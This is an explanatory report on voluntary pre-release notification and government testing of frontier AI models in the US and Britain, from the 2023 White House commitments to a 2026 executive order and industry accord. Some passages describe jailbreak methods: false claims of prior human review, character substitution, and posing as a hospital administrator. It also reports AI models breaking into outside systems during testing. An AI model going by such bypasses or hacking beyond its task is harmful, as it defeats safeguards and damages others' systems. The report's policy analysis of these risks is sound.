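# Voluntary Government Notification Before Frontier AI Releases

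## What telling the government before a release means

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell a government about a new model before anyone outside the company can use it. Several also let government staff test the model first. They do this voluntarily, since neither US federal law nor British law requires it. The practice dates to July 2023, when seven companies made a set of promises at the White House. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). By May 2026, five leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had agreed to let a US government office test their models before release.

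Government interest rose sharply in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Only a closed network of partners received access. Anthropic also briefed the American and British governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

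Most American testing runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. The office reported more than 40 evaluations to date, some on unreleased models, in NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory basis, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak protections. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

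The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Since June 2026, an executive order has made its director responsible for deciding which AI models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for early government review. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model".

### The technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, so which models count changes as the technology improves. The promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Its examples of models already on the market were GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which are no longer considered frontier models.

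Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps them on its own computers and sells access can repair the model later or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights, and after that no repair or government order reaches the copies. Officials who want to do anything about an open-weight model therefore have to act before its release. Yet the American review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 left out open models, according to sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported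 a plan to include them.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with things its developer forbids. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a trick that gets around them. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) defines it as testing by "adversarial processes and techniques". Testers often want a copy of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, and developers frequently give CAISI one, because refusals hide what the model can do. If a model refuses to write an attack on a power grid, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the attack.

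Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and runs for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. It is easy to confuse with the speed of the chips. CSIS, for example, defines the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as operations per second, but the thresholds in the laws it compares are totals.

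A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The one for Mythos Preview was 244 pages long.

Finally, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, not just to the public. By this definition, Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though only selected partners could use it. The distinction matters because the June 2026 order offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to give it to other "trusted partners", and that date may be well before any public launch.

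### Notice, access, approval and publication

News reports conflate four arrangements that give a government very different things. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A company called Alder has trained a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding flaws in the software hospitals use. Alder plans to release it on 1 October.

On 1 September Alder writes to tell a government agency that Heron exists, that it finds software flaws far better than the previous model, and that release is a month away. This is notice. Officials can now ask questions and warn hospitals in general terms, but they have only Alder's word for what Heron can do and don't know which programs are in danger.

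A few days later Alder gives government testers an account and a second copy of Heron that has no safeguards. The testers use that copy to examine a common patient-records program and find eleven flaws. They also discover that the ordinary version stops refusing when a user claims to be a hospital administrator. This is called pre-release access, and it gives officials evidence of their own. They can take the eleven flaws to the company that makes the records program. Alder can fix the weak refusals, delay the release, or release Heron on 1 October exactly as planned.

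If a law instead barred Alder from releasing Heron until the agency consented, this would be approval, also known as licensing or preclearance. If the agency then refused because it was worried about the eleven flaws, Alder would break the law by releasing Heron, even if the testers had done the same work as before.

On release day, Alder publishes safety information about Heron by posting a system card on its website. Its readers include customers, journalists, rival companies and criminals. If Alder had done nothing else, officials would have learned of Heron when everyone else did, too late to get the records program patched before the release.

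Access includes notice, because testers have to know about a model to test it. Otherwise the four can easily occur separately, and the real schemes combine them in different ways. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, which CSIS compares with several others, require developers to publish a safety framework, sometimes in redacted form, but not to give outside testers access to their models. The American testing agreements give the government access, but the results need not be made public. These agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the then US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after public release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's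 *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*.

The worst confusion is between giving the government access to a model and needing its approval to release one. A May 2026 headline, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), suggests an obligation, but the article describes voluntary agreements. The Next Web reports that companies can withdraw from them at any time and that the government has no power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, added to the confusion that spring when he spoke of a possible order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", which describes approval. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence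 Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary access instead, and under section 3(c) it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Whether a scheme is voluntary would matter to a company deciding whether to release on 1 October, because ignoring an approval rule is an offence, while ignoring a voluntary scheme risks the company's reputation and its standing with officials. There is still a serious argument that the legal label matters less than it seems. In a later article, The Next Web called the framework that followed the order a de facto gate, because the benchmarks are classified, the thresholds are undisclosed and companies cannot publicly challenge either. The pressure is probably real, particularly on a company that also sells to the government.

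### What officials can do with the time

A software flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. A model that can find thousands of flaws, as Mythos reportedly did across the major operating systems, helps whoever uses it first, and early access lets defenders be first. In the June order, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, to form a clearinghouse with industry that would check reported flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Governments can also use early access to look for flaws in their own systems. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers during an exercise with the intelligence agencies (*Anthropic's Mythos model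 found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, carried by KIRO 7). This is one anonymous official's account, though it fits with what Anthropic had already announced about the model.

Officials can pass on a warning, too. The plainest example comes from December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, described reporting them promptly to the US government and consulting it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA advised the operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer, post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods that rest on different mathematics. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*,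 collected the first reactions, among them that of Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who wrote that "we were briefed on something" and could not yet give the details. (The advisory credits "Frontier SI companies". President Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "superintelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported.)

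This case is not quite pre-release notice, because the two companies disclosed a discovery made with their models and their statement did not concern any planned release. Outsiders also can't tell how much extra time the early disclosure gave, because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery. The advisory came a month before a 1 January deadline in the NSA's existing plan for new cryptography, as Otto (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, so some of the urgency predated the findings. Still, events followed the sequence that supporters of early notice hope for: a private report, then briefings for the operators who have the most to fix, then a public warning that left out the method.

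Testing the safeguards is a smaller, more routine use of advance notice. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic showed that a user could get past the safety mechanisms by claiming a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then patched both weaknesses.

When flaws can't be patched in time, officials can still prepare by adding staff, rehearsing for an outage or moving critical services to other systems, though they may not have long. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the hacking abilities of the best models would become broadly available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. If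 the agencies were right, notice from one developer gives officials a head start over that developer's customers and a shorter one over everyone else.

### What a developer can gain

Government testers know things that a company cannot lawfully know. People who have worked on weapons can help judge whether a model would help someone build one, and much of what they know is classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part. The developer gets a better assessment than its own staff could produce, at least if officials are free to share it.

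The goodwill that companies gain from taking part is harder to measure. The Next Web interprets the agreements as a way for companies to show cooperation before Congress compels it. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and also stimulates demand in a security market driven by fear. Developers that join the June 2026 scheme also gain influence, because they can help choose which trusted partners get a model early. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by the law firm Linklaters, identifies this as an advantage.

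A company may also notify the government early in the hope of avoiding a sudden intervention. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its new model Fable. Anthropic could comply only by suspending Fable for every customer. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says the reported cause was a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that drew out hacking abilities Fable was supposed to withhold. Anthropic objected that probably no developer can yet make a model proof against jailbreaks. A company would much rather have that argument in private, before customers depend on the product. But Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google,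 Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024, and it still received the directive. Early contact may lower the odds of a sudden intervention but does not rule one out, and a government without any power to approve releases can still take a model off the market by other means.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

The June 2026 order gave officials 60 days to design the review framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites a White House official who said they finished by the deadline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the text was still secret on 10 September.

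| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | White House |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join | White House |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety (President Trump revokes it in January 2025) | CSIS |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit | CSIS |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | CSIS |
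| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act | CSIS |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | MeriTalk |
| September 2025 | California enacts its frontier AI transparency law, SB 53 | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
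| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic announces the export control directive on Fable | Center for AI Safety |
| August 2026 | The White House completes its voluntary review framework | Axios |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography | Otto |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI describe their early disclosure to the government | Anthropic |

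## The 2023 US commitments and later public pledges

A public pledge is the lightest form a scheme can take. Companies agree to a list of promises and a government announces it, without an enforceable contract or a new law. A pledge can be ready in days and cover much of an industry at once. Anyone can also read it, whereas the August 2026 review framework was not public when the White House finished it.

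A pledge works as a promise of notice only if it specifies which official the company will notify, about which models, how long before release, and in how much detail. The main pledges of 2023 to 2026 leave most of this unspecified.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). In shortened form, they promised to:

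1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
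8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the commitments in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The definition of covered models changed between rounds.

The red-teaming commitment is the most detailed. Companies agreed to give "significant attention" to weapons risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The hacking item covers "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", so the 2023 commitments already included the concern behind the 2026 framework. For external red-teaming, companies would draw on "independent domain experts", a term that covers private contractors as well as government testers.

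The red-teaming clause also sets no deadline for completing the tests. The White House's introduction to the commitments describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and includes external testing in that duty, so the natural reading is that testing comes before release. Even then, companies would not have to notify any official. The clause also applies to "major public releases", so it arguably would not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

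The information-sharing commitment comes closest to government notification. Its heading covers "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and includes governments, but companies promised only to "work toward" such sharing. The only firm obligation in the paragraph underneath is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities, and companies will engage with governments "as appropriate". Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This arguably met the firm obligation, and it didn't require them to tell an official about any particular model.

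So the original text contains no promise to notify a government before a release. Alder, the invented company with the flaw-finding model Heron, could have kept all eight commitments without telling the agency anything. It would have joined the forum, hired a private red team in August and published a report on 1 October.

The reporting commitment has a related gap. Companies' public reports have to cover their tests for dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is sensible, since publishing some findings could help attackers. But officials would most want to see the findings withheld for this reason, and no clause requires companies to send them to anybody.

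The White House presented the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were valuable but had to lead to binding regulation. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expected them to supply "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed such a law, so the commitments arguably still stand by their own terms.

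### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments came closer to getting advance notice of new models at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for testing new models. The British government's announcement described a role for both sides in testing the next generation of models, "both before and after models are deployed". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". The plan implied notice without stating it, because governments would have to know about a model to test it before deployment.

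However, the plan was only a statement by the summit's chair of what the participants in one session had agreed, not a list of duties signed by the companies. It did not specify which models would go to testers, how early, or with what access. A company could therefore have claimed to be complying if it handed over a model on the afternoon before launch.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China, as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

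In Commitment VII, companies agreed to publish how they carry out the earlier commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. If they withhold more detailed information from the public, they "should still share" it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

This partly fills the gap in the 2023 reporting commitment, because it provides a channel for sensitive findings. But it does not commit companies to give notice of a release. The information covered is about how a company runs its safety framework, which need not include the existence of a new model. There is also no deadline, so a company that briefed its government six months after a release would not have broken the commitment. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves much to the company's judgement. And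 because the clause mentions only home governments, it gives an American developer no particular reason to tell Britain anything.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), by Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, addressed when companies should notify the government. None of the voluntary frameworks it reviewed required companies to share information before deployment. It proposed that companies report to the government AI safety institutes as soon as their own tests reveal a "precursory capability", an early component of a dangerous ability. Under such a rule, Alder might have written to the agency in June, when a half-trained Heron first found a simple flaw in one program. The timing would depend on what Alder knew rather than on a launch date it could move. Many of these early warnings would concern capabilities that never became dangerous, and the institute would need enough staff to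 read them.

### The accord of September 2026

By autumn 2026, the US government had testing agreements with five developers and a finished review framework, but neither was used in the next public pledge.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some news reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here just means AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

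The accord came together quickly. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarised reports by Semafor and Politico that traced the idea for the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. The executives had a pressing reason to act, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

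Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
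- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of these layers involves a government, and the reports go no further than the board. Their stated purpose is to give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public", according to the accord as quoted in webindia123's wire story *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Because the controls operate during training, directors might well learn about a dangerous model months before its release, but the accord does not require them to tell CAISI, the NSA or anyone else in government. On this point it is weaker than Seoul's Commitment VII, which at least lists governments among the recipients.

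The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments on auditing. The commitments had outsiders test the models, whereas the accord has an auditor examine whether the company's controls work. Such an auditor could help a notice scheme, for instance by confirming that the company had told officials about every model it should have, but the accord does not include this in the auditor's job.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The phrase has no legal force, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said this was because it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This reason is odd because CAISI was already testing such models.

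Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. Whether a company signed is weak evidence of whether it notifies the government before releasing a model. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models before release, while Meta and Nvidia, which did sign, were not among the five developers with testing agreements at that point.

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published a set of deadlines. They came out of a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

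| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check compliance |

Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has announced a roadmap by 31 December. Other items are less strict. Companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the deadline for auditors covers hiring them, not finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still have met the deadline. The accord had no officials to ask companies for dates. The meeting added them, but it did not require companies to tell them about coming models.

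### What can hold a company to its pledge

Breaking a public promise can hurt a company's reputation with its customers, its staff and the officials it deals with, but only if outsiders can see the breach. Anyone can notice when a developer releases a major model without the report it promised in 2023, and researchers have scored companies on their record. But if a developer decides that sharing a finding with its government would not be "appropriate", probably nobody outside the company will ever know. Because notice is given privately, concern for reputation gives companies little reason to provide it unless the government or an auditor publishes who gave notice and when.

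Even when the facts come out, the penalty is uncertain. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give hacking "significant attention" in its red-teaming, but the wording is so loose that whether it broke the promise is debatable. The newspaper relied on company emails, not on any report OpenAI had published under the pledge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which doesn't suggest that it expected investors to withdraw. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

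Consumer law seems to offer a firmer basis for enforcement, at least in theory. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises, including promises they were not legally required to make. To do the same with a safety pledge, the FTC would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choices. A promise to publish a safety report for every major model might pass that test, but a promise to work toward information sharing almost certainly would not, because it is very hard to prove that a company isn't working toward something. Most people who pay for a chatbot may also not care whether the NSA was notified before its release. A more basic obstacle is that a company deceives nobody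 by failing to notify the government if it never promised to do so.

The FTC may also be reluctant to bring such a case. When President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball pointed out, not the FTC. Even if the FTC doesn't act, state attorneys general can sue under their own consumer laws. Private plaintiffs harmed by a break-in can also sue without relying on a broken pledge. A class action against OpenAI, over an incident in which its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, relies on a California computer-fraud statute.

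Investors may have better claims than customers. Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a stock market listing, and US securities law punishes material false statements in a prospectus. If a developer told investors that it notified the government before every major release and then skipped one, investors could argue that it had hidden a business risk from them. That argument would be plausible after the sudden export control directive on Fable in June 2026.

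The remaining incentive is the prospect of legislation. A company that expects Congress to act has good reason to keep its promises, because breaking them would strengthen the case for a strict law. But the threat has to be believable. In 2023 the White House said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Three years later President Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. Speaker Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". The accord states only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". State legislatures pose a more believable threat, since California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025.

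A pledge can also make a law less likely, and so reduce the pressure to keep the pledge. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, had argued two weeks earlier in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments need enforceable standards and independent oversight. The accord has no enforceable standards, but it may bring some independent oversight, depending on how free the auditors are to criticise the companies that hire them.

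## Signed access agreements and the 2026 US review framework

Unlike the public pledges, a signed agreement specifies which government office is notified of a new model and whether that office's staff can use the model before release. Companies sign voluntarily and can withdraw. The US government has made such agreements with individual developers since 2024. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a common framework, in addition to these agreements, for models that are unusually good at hacking.

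### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 memorandums, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

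NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders have to guess at the details. A developer that updates a model every few weeks must decide which updates count as "major", and "before" a release could mean a month ahead or a few hours. The companies later renegotiated both agreements with CAISI, but outsiders can't tell what changed because neither version is public.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed access agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails. Some testing practices under the agreements are public, including the use of classified environments and of model copies with weakened safeguards. The public does not know how many days CAISI gets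 to test a model, whether testers may keep a copy, or what happens when a developer disputes a finding.

The Next Web reported in May that companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and no published term sets a notice period or a penalty. Suppose Alder, the invented company with the flaw-finding model Heron, had signed an agreement and then disliked what the testers found. It could apparently withdraw in mid-September and still release Heron on 1 October. The testers would already know about the eleven flaws, but whether they could keep using Heron to look for more would depend on terms that only Alder and the government have read.

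The Congressional Research Service noted two gaps in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every frontier developer. The new signatures in 2026 narrowed the second gap. On transparency, the American and British institutes voluntarily published joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but most of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 have no public report. Some of this confidentiality is useful, since a company will hand over an unfinished model more readily if its flaws won't appear in the press, but it also keeps customers from finding out whether the company fixed those flaws.

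### Britain's memoranda

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The British government has published the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda, so they are easier to judge than the American agreements, but they are much vaguer about testing. They are not legally binding and mostly concern AI in public services, investment and research. Both describe cooperation with UK AISI in general terms and set no timetable for handing over models.

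British testers probably don't get their access through the memoranda. UK AISI tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024, months before Anthropic or OpenAI signed anything of this kind with Britain. The working terms (how early, which version of the model, who may see the results) must therefore be in other, unpublished arrangements. Britain has published the general promises but not the access terms, and the United States has published only a summary of what the access is for, so a developer looking for an agreement to copy would find little in either country.

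### The draft that President Trump withdrew

The 2026 US framework began as a stricter proposal. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings about Mythos Preview and similar models, one with companies and one with trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model before federal, state or local governments used it. The plan would have controlled which models governments could deploy, but not releases to anyone else.

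By the third week of May the White House had a draft executive order that covered releases. It proposed a 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, The Next Web reported. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he was worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Technology executives had already assembled at the White House, according to lawyers at Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*).

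Accounts differ on whether the draft's 90-day review was mandatory. The Next Web says it was. If so, President Trump rejected a form of compulsory access in favor of a voluntary one. If the draft was voluntary too, the main change was a shorter window, 30 days instead of 90, which is a much smaller concession to the industry. The White House has not released the draft, which would settle the question.

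### Section 3 of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later, on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the government's own computer security. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review of new models. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

Under clause (a), these agencies develop a classified benchmark to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The text mentions no other danger, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

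The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others, none of whom can veto it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision lies with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The drafting leaves some doubt about what the director decides. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so the director might set the threshold, rule on each model, or do both. Lawyers have mostly assumed that the director rules on models. In either case, a developer has no right to see the assessment, because officials share it only "as appropriate".

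A White House fact sheet described the benchmark a little differently, as one "against which industry may assess their models" (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). That version would be more useful to developers, who could check for themselves whether a model was close to the threshold. But they would need staff with security clearances to run the tests, and small companies rarely have any.

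Clause (b) describes three things that developers "would be able to" do. All are options.

1. **Ask.** A developer can find out whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. Alder could ask about Heron in June, while training was under way. The order sets no deadline for a reply, so Alder might still be waiting in September.
2. **Hand over the model.** The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The conditions attached to this mostly protect the developer. Officials have to keep the model confidential and secure, guard against insiders, and respect limits on how they use the company's intellectual property.
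3. **Help choose the trusted partners.** Alder might propose ten hospital networks and the maker of the patient-records program. Officials might want to add a military hospital or drop a foreign-owned network. The order has no rule for what happens if the two sides disagree.

The protections in the second item matter because the government would collect unreleased models from several rival companies. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract hostile hackers. It also expected that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

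Clause (c) prohibits reading any of this as a licensing scheme, but the prohibition covers only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5(a) of the White House order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control, which the government used against Anthropic's Fable ten days after the signing. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So if officials began treating the voluntary review as a condition of release, a developer couldn't sue them for breaking clause (c) and would have to find some other law they had broken.

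The order also provided no new money, so agencies have to do the work from existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources they would have for building the benchmark. The Service also said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

### The framework of August 2026

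A White House official told Axios on 3 August that officials had met their 1 August deadline for turning clause (b) into a working procedure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order had asked officials to design the framework "with AI developers" but let them choose which ones.

The next day White House staff went through the text with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Google also attended, though one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework came up. The Chinese business outlet Yicai counted more than ten companies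 (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). A month later Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. These accounts are compatible if only a few smaller companies were admitted.

Foreign governments seem to have learned no more than the public did. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not answer. The uncertainty is awkward for Britain because UK AISI tests many of the same models.

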